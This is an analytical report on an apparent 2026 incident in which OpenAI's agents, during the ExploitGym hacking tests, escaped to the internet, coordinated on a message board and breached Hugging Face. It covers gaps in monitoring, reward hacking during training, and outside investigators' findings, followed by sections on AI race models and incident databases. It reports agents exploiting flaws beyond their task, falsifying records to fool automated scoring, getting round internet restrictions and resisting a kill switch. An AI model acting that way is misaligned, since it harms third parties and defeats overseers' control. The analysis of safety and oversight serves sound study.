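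The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse, because the leaders knew by then that something in the tests had led to a serious compromise of an internal service. They fixed the flaws they had found and reported one to the software's maker, but OpenAI's agents were still inclined to look for new flaws when they got stuck. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight GMT on 8 July. Anyone who had known about the forbidden internet access in May would have had good reason to expect another attempt.

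Normalisation of deviance may also have played a part. Since April, agents had been writing files where they should not, and for weeks this didn't seem to have harmed anyone outside OpenAI. An on-call engineer who had seen several odd but harmless incidents might not have thought another was a reason to interrupt a test. This is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published the reasoning of the people who let the test continue. OpenAI says it is still conducting a separate review of how it responds to such warnings.

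### Why the tests had fewer safeguards

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI uses the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In its products, separate programs called classifiers detect and block dangerous hacking requests. If OpenAI had left them on during the test, it would have measured how well the classifiers blocked requests and might have mistaken a capable model for a weak one. A customer who later got past the classifiers could then have used abilities that OpenAI did not know about.

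This is a good reason to remove anything that stops a model from attempting the task, but it does not apply to monitoring, which can alert a person without making the task harder for the model. OpenAI has monitors that read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before acting. Before July, OpenAI used these monitors on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its monitoring had concentrated on coding, which explains the gap but does not justify testing an unusually persistent model's hacking without these monitors.

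OpenAI also left out the standing instructions that tell its commercial agents to stay within bounds. When it added ChatGPT's instructions and software to ExploitGym after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The same reduction would have left about seven of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack. Seven agents could still do damage, and a single success could spread to many others because the agents copied one another's discoveries, but so few agents might never have found one another.

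OpenAI claims that the chain-of-thought monitoring it was using in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which means no later than 10 July. By late August, OpenAI had improved its monitoring's ability to detect the behaviour seen in this incident, so the system was partly being tested on a case it had been adjusted to catch. The result doesn't show how well the monitors available in early July would have done.

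An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, which might not have happened. Staff received and investigated alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and each time the tests continued or soon resumed.

Measuring a dangerous ability before release is a proper purpose that may justify some risk. But the restart was more blameworthy because OpenAI had a safer option, which was to keep the tests paused until its existing monitors covered them. Restarting without that monitoring, two days after finding a serious compromise, comes close to recklessness. Whether it was reckless depends on what the people who approved the restart knew about the earlier warnings, and on OpenAI's account they knew less than the company did as a whole.

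### Unsolved tasks and training that rewarded cheating

Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators had suggested that a fraction of the tasks might be impossible, though some of the 198 may only have been very hard.

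Removing every unsolved task would have made the test less useful, because tasks that older models can't solve are the best way to detect a stronger one. It would have been better to let agents report that a task seemed impossible and stop. OpenAI instead gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow, because it wanted to measure their maximum ability. It later found that the agents that reasoned longest were more likely to join the message board.

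Training had also rewarded the models for cheating. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score, so training made similar behaviour more likely. This form of reward hacking is more serious than flattery because the agent had to get past a security barrier.

Broken tasks make the problem worse. Suppose a model attempts a solvable task 100 times, succeeding honestly in 50 attempts and reaching the right answer by cheating in three. If the scoring checks only the answer, about 6 per cent of the rewarded attempts are cheating (3 ÷ 53). If the task is impossible to solve honestly, the three cheating attempts are the only ones rewarded, so the model learns only how to cheat from it.

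OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but uses too many to make sure that every one is solvable. In a later review, OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the break-in. The evidence that it did is fairly strong, because the agents' behaviour in July closely resembled what training had rewarded.

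### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. In the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack. They also found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Agents often acknowledged in their working notes that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part.

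The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring system. News reports commonly described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers, but within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. In their notes, they assumed that the scoring system would also check whether they had obtained the answer honestly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed with the answers they already had.

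OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for solutions online, although its shorter account also describes the agents' concern with scoring. The difference affects the remedy. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have helped, because the agents already had them, but giving the agents an acceptable way to abandon an impossible task might have prevented this attack.

"Motive" here means the purpose recorded in the agents' notes. These notes are better evidence than the apology that Replit's agent generated after deleting a database, because the agents wrote them while acting. But a model's notes may leave out some of what determines its behaviour. Agents also falsified records, on a small scale, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' notes about this tampering focused on deceiving the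 automated scoring, not people.

### The limits on the inquiry

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts. Because the transcripts were so long, the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

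OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week of it. The agreed scope left out:

- the earlier incidents during training, including the warnings in May
- the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems
- OpenAI's investigation of the incident
- the changes OpenAI planned to make.

OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. It let the investigators quote at most 30 passages from the models' notes, although their private report had included over 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI commented on the report's tone and emphasis, and the investigators made some changes in response.

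Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by concern that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their findings. Their openness about these pressures makes the report more credible, but a company that can decline to invite investigators next time has influence over them even if it never threatens to do so.

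The inquiry's more important limit is its scope. The investigators were there to explain why the agents behaved as they did, so they did not try to establish why staff let the test continue on 27 June or who approved the restart on 7 July. By contrast, Cruise's lawyers examined what the company's staff had told regulators but not the safety of its cars. A full account of OpenAI's incident would need to investigate both the agents' behaviour and the staff's conduct.

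OpenAI's own reports do not supply the missing information. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and includes none of the employees' reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that it also omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. Those instructions would help show whether anyone had told the agents to stay inside the test. In Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so it can demand answers that visitors cannot, but is still part of the organisation under review.

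Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, also called for "radical transparency" and for $100 million in computing power to build defences against such attacks, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. MK.ru's *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' actions. A notification does not establish that an agent broke in, and the article does not say how many organisations suffered damage.

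### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured hacking tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests went back to April and that one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

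Misconfiguration is easier to prevent than what happened at OpenAI, where the agents also used previously unknown flaws, because staff can check settings before a test starts. Misconfiguration explains how a model reached a real organisation, but not why the public didn't hear about the earliest test until at least three months later. Even if a contractor had made the mistake, that wouldn't settle who was responsible, because the laboratory would still have decided to run a model capable of hacking without checking the contractor's work.

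### Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's changes

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years. He explained why in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main argument, that OpenAI proceeds by trial and error, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

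Robinson traced this method to what he called "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. He wanted laboratories to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, which have several layers of protection so that one mistake does not cause a disaster.

Such layers protect more when they fail independently. If three barriers each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in 1,000. If the same weakness causes every failure, all three will fail together one time in ten, which is no better than a single barrier. OpenAI says in its technical report that safeguards must be independent of one another.

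The events of early July support Robinson's description. OpenAI found a failure, repaired it and carried on, and the next failure harmed another company within a week. Trial and error is a reasonable way to learn when the errors are small and affect the people running the trial, but it is much harder to defend when they harm outsiders.

Robinson's argument should be treated with some caution. His job was to write safety reports, so he is a better witness to OpenAI's general habits than to its decisions in June and July. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out that aviation and nuclear power also learned many of their rules from disasters. No laboratory can foresee everything a new model might do, and OpenAI was running these tests to discover dangerous abilities before customers had access to them.

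In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, another former OpenAI safety engineer, accuses the company of neglecting "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident entirely. She also argues that talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. The missing monitors and the decision to restart support her first point, but better engineering might not have stopped every agent, because some of the flaws were new.

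OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier and has changed its rules:

- Monitors must now cover all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools.
- After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- New procedures will specify who must respond to a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart.
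- Training will increasingly reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

The 30-minute rule is probably the most important of these changes because staff now need a reason to let a test continue. On 27 June, a test could continue unless someone saw a need to stop it. The June alert was genuine, and if the rule had been in force and OpenAI had classed the alert as severe, the rule would have required a pause two weeks before the break-in.

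The rule will work only if false alerts are rare. Suppose OpenAI runs 50,000 agents in a week and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff would receive 50 false alerts and could spend up to 25 hours checking them. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 100, they would receive 500 and could spend up to 250 hours. Because of automation complacency, staff who have dismissed hundreds of false alerts are likely to check the next one less carefully.

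OpenAI replied to Robinson, in a statement quoted by Mint, that it was also expanding its work with outside evaluators and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. It had already done both by then. These costly steps count against the claim that the company learned nothing from what happened in July. However, Tom's Hardware reports that Robinson also cited a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. OpenAI's new rules give staff the authority to halt a test, but staff also need a shutdown mechanism that works when an agent is already out of bounds.

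## Whether competition makes organisations deploy too early

A company that stops a test or holds back a model gives its rivals time to catch up. Theorists have argued that this pressure can make every company less careful than it would like to be. Their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but there is little direct evidence about real launches, and the events of 2026 offer support both for and against the theory. Anthropic made a safety promise depend on its lead over competitors, while OpenAI shelved a model soon after a close rival had released one.

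### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

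A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ. Against this, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

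se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. At that level the second team has nothing to gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2:

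| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all raise the risk here. Information raises it because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, as does a leader that can see a rival close behind. In other cases, adding teams can lower the risk. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

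The race also leaves the teams worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms and gives a formula for each firm's expected payoff. With two firms, full information and maximum enmity, each firm has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the winner has a 58 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Each firm's expected payoff is therefore 0.29, counting a safe win as 1. If both took full precautions, the more capable firm would still win and each firm's expected payoff would be 0.5. But a firm that took full precautions alone would often lose to the other.

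### What the race model assumes

In the model, the winner takes everything and the race ends. A company that launches the second chatbot can still find customers, so it loses less by waiting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries choosing whether to pause work on superintelligence. It lets the winner's advantage vary from nothing to the whole prize, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. It assumes rather than measures a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing, which even a selfish country would have reason to avoid if finishing first brought little advantage.

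Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution slows a team down. A month of extra testing does, but some precautions take almost no time. The monitors that OpenAI left out of its hacking tests would not have made the tasks harder for its agents. A company that omits such a quick precaution may be badly organised rather than under pressure from rivals.

Another assumption, that a disaster harms the teams as much as everyone else, makes the model too optimistic. Rite Aid's customers and the people billed under Robodebt bore harms that the decision-makers mostly escaped. An organisation whose decision-makers are shielded in this way has less reason for caution than a team in the model.

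The finding about information is the least secure. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes later research in which publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except when rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. It also describes work by Stafford and Trager, who found that a leader with a comfortable advantage may gain by sharing some technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race. The 2013 result concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it does not justify keeping safety test results secret.

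### The most optimistic organisation decides

Organisations can deploy too early even if they are not rivals and want only the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several actors who can each take a step that affects everyone. Each estimates the step's value with some error and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. The group therefore acts on its highest estimate, which is often too high, much as Zillow tended to buy the houses it had overvalued.

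Suppose deploying a system is worth −1 to society, and each organisation's estimate has a normally distributed error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An organisation deploys if its error is greater than 1, which happens with probability p = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the errors of N organisations are independent, the probability that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability that at least one deploys is therefore:

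P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − 0.841ᴺ

If each organisation independently judges correctly 84 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one judges wrongly is 58 per cent with five organisations and 82 per cent with ten.

Real organisations probably don't make independent errors, because they use similar benchmarks and hire people with similar training. The table shows what happens if half or all of the variance in their errors is shared. The last column assumes that their errors are independent but that they pool their estimates and act on the average.

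| Organisations | Independent errors | Half the variance shared | Identical errors | Pooled independent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% | 0.1% |

Shared errors weaken the curse because each extra organisation adds less to the chance that at least one estimate is wildly optimistic. They also make pooling estimates less useful, because averaging reduces individual errors but not shared ones. Five organisations that share half the variance of their errors would still deploy 10 per cent of the time after averaging their estimates. If every laboratory relies on the same faulty safety test, comparing results will not expose the fault.

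Organisations can reduce the danger without reaching agreement. If their errors are independent, a majority vote among five would approve the deployment only 3 per cent of the time. Each organisation can also require a higher estimate before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is about 1 rather than 0 for four organisations considering projects that are as likely to be good as bad. In the example above, raising the threshold to 1 would cut the chance of a deployment from 50 to 9 per cent.

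This caution also blocks some good projects. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, argues that people who defied their peers have done far more good than harm, and gives Harriet Tubman and the medical reformer Ignaz Semmelweis as examples. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may support this view, though they suspect that people remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. The objection is stronger for whistleblowing than for a product launch, because a whistleblower gives other people information to judge, while a company that launches a dangerous product exposes them to it before they can object.

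### An experiment on racing

Neither model shows how people behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reviews earlier contest experiments and notes that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the prize. The effect varies with the rules and a player's standing.

In their own experiment, they paired online participants and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more in that round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level.

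A winning or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on their group. Over nine rounds, each player's expected points would be:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 |
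| 90% | 59 | 7 |

Racing therefore cost the pair nothing when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but it was ruinous at 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no difference. A player's general appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. Players in the 10 per cent group, which was added later, seem to have chosen Unsafe more often than the other groups, though a caption in the paper contradicts the text on this.

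The findings about competition come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if their opponent had chosen Unsafe in that round. For a player who otherwise had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe, that raises the chance to about 65 per cent. Another analysis, which accounts for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, gives an odds ratio of only 1.3, which could be due to chance.

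The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were ahead tended to be more likely to choose Safe again, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

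The experiment also cannot show that competition itself made people less careful, because every participant had a rival. A comparison group playing alone would have tested that directly. The setbacks harmed only the players who took the risks, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a company acts when its failures would injure other people.

### Company documents and expert opinion

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) used company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work to look for effects of competition at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. The study compared the companies' ethics structures, how much authority those structures had, the competitive pressure on each company, how staff could raise concerns, and what happened as a result. All four companies had visible commitments to responsible AI, but Frimpong concluded that the people overseeing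 them often had only an advisory role and lost influence when the company was in a hurry.

That conclusion is plausible, but the choice of cases weakens it. Frimpong selected companies that had faced both strong competition and public controversy, so the study cannot show whether companies under less pressure treat their ethics staff better. Robodebt's officials ignored legal advice even though they had no competitors. Frimpong found less visible conflict at Microsoft but still took the case as a sign that mature oversight remains at risk, so it is hard to see what evidence would have counted against the theory.

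The timing also makes the Google case weaker evidence about competition. The ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell left Google in 2020 and 2021, well before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 intensified the race to release chatbots. Google had competitors then too, but Frimpong had no internal records showing that they affected how it treated the two researchers. A stronger study would compare how long the same company spent on testing before and after a rival announced a similar product, and would examine what its managers wrote about the deadline.

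Saeri and colleagues' panel of specialists gave "competitive dynamics" an average severity of 3.49 out of 5. This tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest rating among 24 risks. The panel estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competition would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With practical, cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to 7 per cent, one of the largest reductions for any risk.

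These figures do not test whether competition causes early deployment, because the definition given to the experts already included the claim that competition increases the risk of unsafe releases. An expert who doubted this could give a low rating but could not reject the premise. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. They rated only the risks they knew about, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. Some had put themselves forward for the study. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through channels they could track, and only 163 of them completed the survey. The panel's view that ordinary measures could more than halve the risk is an opinion, though one that is useful to policymakers.

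### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

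The new policy resembles the race model's rule that a leading team is safer the larger its lead. It is good evidence that competition affects what a laboratory is willing to promise, but weaker evidence about deployment, because it does not show that Anthropic released a model it would otherwise have held back. Anthropic can reasonably argue that if a careful laboratory stops alone, a careless one may finish first. In the race model only the winner's precautions count, which supports this argument, but every laboratory can say the same about its rivals.

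OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face break-in fits the model less well. In August it announced that it had paused deployment-focused training for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) says it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The Press Trust of India reported a broader pause in September, after an agent got round OpenAI's internet restrictions. This pause covered all other training, testing and use of software tools by the company's most capable models. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

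Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 only six days before that report. A laboratory that always put speed first would have released its own model in response. Anthropic held back some work too, pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The pauses are limited evidence against the race model. They came after agents had broken into other organisations' systems, when politicians and customers were watching, so they show that a public accident can outweigh competition for a time. They do not show that either company would have stopped after a private warning, and OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July despite one. Shelving a model was also much easier for OpenAI than it would have been for a laboratory with nothing else to sell, because OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September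 and the shelved model would have replaced it after only a few weeks.

If laboratories paused together, none would have to fear losing ground to the others. Bostrom and colleagues describe how American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA, and did so until a conference the following February settled on guidelines. But any single laboratory can break a joint pause, so the unilateralist's curse also applies in reverse. If a pause is worth +1 and ten laboratories judge its value with the same independent errors as before, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one will wrongly refuse.

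### The case for releasing early

An early release can reduce safety, but it can also reveal faults that testing misses. Suppose a fault affects one user in 10,000. A test with 1,000 people has about a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. A release to 50,000 people has a 99 per cent chance and would expose about five of them to the fault, whereas a release to 500 million would expose about 50,000. OpenAI has long defended a version of this approach, which it calls iterative deployment. Supporters also argue that people should experience the faults of today's systems before companies build more powerful ones.

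This is a good argument for releasing a system gradually, but not for releasing it quickly to everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* counts staged deployment among the precautions that slow a developer down. A small release also reveals only the faults that a company measures, and OpenAI did not measure flattery when it trialled its flattering update. A trial can also harm people who never agreed to take part, as Elaine Herzberg's death during Uber's road tests showed.

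The claim about future systems depends on how competitors respond. A release that reveals faults without speeding up anyone's work gives society time to prepare while the stakes are low, but that time gets shorter if each release draws more investment and pushes rivals to build stronger models sooner. The race model cannot show which will happen, because its teams release only once and learn nothing from one another's failures.

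Delaying a useful system can also do harm. Suppose a medical tool would save 100 lives a month but has a 5 per cent chance of containing a fault that would kill 1,000 people. During three months of testing, 300 people would die whom the tool could have saved. Even if the testing was certain to catch the fault, it would prevent only 50 deaths on average. If the tool would save ten lives a month, the delay would be worthwhile, because it would lead to 30 deaths and prevent an average of 50. Waymo's supporters can reasonably argue that if its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, expanding more slowly also leads to avoidable injuries.

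The argument that delay harms the public is weakest in crowded markets, where the pressure to hurry is greatest. If three rivals already sell a similar chatbot, the public loses little when a fourth company waits a month, though that company may lose a great deal. A company's own estimate of how much delay would harm the public should therefore be checked against what people can already buy.

### Whether lawsuits and reputation reward caution

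Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, because customers may leave a company that harms people, and courts may make it pay. Saeri and colleagues' panel judged AI developers moderately to highly vulnerable to most risks, mainly through lawsuits, damage to their reputations and action by regulators. Frimpong argues that delays, compliance and repairing the damage can cost a company more than it saves by weakening its oversight. Cruise, for example, lost far more by staying silent about one collision than it would have by reporting it honestly.

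How much caution this produces depends on how much of the harm a company expects to pay for. Suppose launching three months early would earn $20 million but add a 10 per cent chance of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $50 million, so it would be better for society if the company waited. If the company expects to pay for half of any harm, its expected cost is $25 million and it will wait. If it expects to pay for a quarter, its expected cost is $12.5 million and launching early is profitable.

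A company can end up paying for very little of the harm it causes. Rite Aid paid no fine, and many of the people its staff wrongly stopped probably never learned that face recognition was the reason. A company also cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to prevent the largest disasters. Payment often comes late, too. Zillow agreed to settle with its shareholders almost five years after it stopped buying houses, and the managers who decided how many to buy are not paying the settlement.

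## What the cases share and what incident records add

Competition is only one of the incentives that can lead an organisation to deploy too early. The Australian and Dutch welfare agencies and the US Department of Veterans Affairs had no competitors, yet each deployed a system without adequate checks. Comparing the cases shows which causes are well supported. Records of thousands of other incidents give some evidence of whether these cases are typical, but less than their number suggests.

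### Thirteen cases compared

The table grades the evidence that each cause affected a decision:

- **A**: an official inquiry established it from documents or testimony.
- **B**: it rests on an account by someone involved, or on a regulator's complaint that quotes internal documents but that no court has tested.
- **C**: the condition existed, or somebody alleges that it did, but its effect on a decision is a guess.

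Only A and B count as causes here. The table leaves out Epic's sepsis model and the break-ins during Anthropic's tests because little is known about the decision-making behind them.

| Case | Reward for deploying | Missing competence | Failed check | Warning before the harm | Who received it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A$1 billion in promised savings (A) | Officials who were not lawyers misread the law (A) | Officials misled Cabinet and the Ombudsman (A) | Yes | Senior officials and, in weaker form, the minister | A court case |
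| Dutch childcare benefits | Anti-fraud work had to pay for itself (C) | Reviewers did not know why a claim scored highly (C) | Judges upheld all-or-nothing repayment (A) | Only after families had lost benefits | Managers | A new court ruling |
| Uber | One operator per car allowed more test cars (A) | Managers underestimated complacency (A) | Supervisors seldom watched recordings of operators (A) | Yes | Supervisors | The fatal crash |
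| Cruise | Expansion in San Francisco (C) | None shown | Some regulators did not hear about the dragging (B) | None known, but engineers asked next day about stopping | Chief executive | California suspended its permits |
| Zillow | A target for purchases (C) | Forecasts were too inaccurate (B) | Managers adjusted the model's prices (C) | Possibly, from analysts | Investors | Losses in its own accounts |
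| Rite Aid | Catching shoplifters (C) | Nobody measured the rate of false alerts (B) | Staff skipped most outcome records (B) | Yes | An executive, among others | Rite Aid ended it in 2020 |
| Veterans Affairs | Fast access for staff (A) | Leaders compared chatbots to search engines (A) | The tools were not classed as high-impact (A) | A general one, and no injury is documented | The department | Still in use |
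| ChatGPT update | Users liked it in a trial (B) | No test for flattery (B) | Testers' doubts did not stop the launch (B) | A vague one | Those deciding on the launch | OpenAI withdrew it |
| Grok | More use of X (C) | A very small safety team (C) | X's risk reports left Grok out (C) | Yes | Unknown, but it was in the press | Restrictions after protests |
| Replit | None shown | The user did not know that tests used live data (B) | No software enforced the code freeze (B) | None known | Nobody | The deletion was already complete |
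| PocketOS | The host wanted agents on its platform (C) | The founder's token gave full access (B) | No delay on deletions by software (B) | Yes | An employee of the host | The deletion was already complete |
| Amazon's Kiro | A target for using AI (C) | None shown | Excessive access and no second approval (B) | None known | Nobody | The outage ended after 13 hours |
| Hugging Face break-in | Measuring full hacking ability (B) | Leaders did not know what the agents' messages meant (B) | Tests continued or resumed after alerts (B) | Yes | On-call staff and some leaders | OpenAI's own alert, after the break-in |

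A failed check counts as a cause in 11 of the 13 cases, missing competence in nine and a reward in only five. This order partly reflects which causes leave evidence. Investigators can easily establish that nobody watched a recording, but they usually need internal messages to prove a motive. Detailed official inquiries into Robodebt, Uber and Veterans Affairs each found that a reward had affected a decision, so rewards may have mattered in more than five cases.

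The choice of cases also inflates the number of failed checks. If a second engineer had refused to approve the Kiro repair, the outage would not have happened and the case would not be in the table.

Six of the cases had a clear warning before the harm. The warning often went to someone who probably could not change the system, as at Railway (PocketOS's host), or who knew only part of the problem, as at OpenAI. But in Australia's Robodebt case, the warning reached people who had the power to stop the scheme, so better reporting lines would probably have helped the government less than Railway or OpenAI.

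As with Zillow and Robodebt, deployments in the other cases tended to end sooner when the organisation itself quickly noticed or felt the harm. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, while Rite Aid's system, whose errors harmed customers, ran for eight years. Grok fits this pattern less well, because its pictures were public from the start but X still took about two weeks to block most of them.

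### What incident databases contain

Thirteen well-documented cases cannot show how common each cause is. Public databases hold far more incidents, but most of their entries come from news reports. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three of these databases in *Whose Risks Count?* and found 9,001 separate incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Editors had selected 2,872 of these for the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, a similar collection. The other 6,129 came from a monitor that groups news stories about AI and is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

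News coverage favours large companies that operate in English. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76 per cent of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to companies' financial filings. These five firms have so many users that they may well cause more incidents, but newspapers are also much more likely to report a fault in Google Search than the same fault in a regional insurer's software.

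The number of entries in an incident database is a poor guide to trends in harm. The AI Incident Database held 1,256 incidents in November 2025 and 1,597 in July 2026, a rise of 27 per cent. AI systems may have caused more harm, but people may also have deployed more of them, journalists may have written more about them, or editors may have worked through a backlog.

### Causes inferred from news reports

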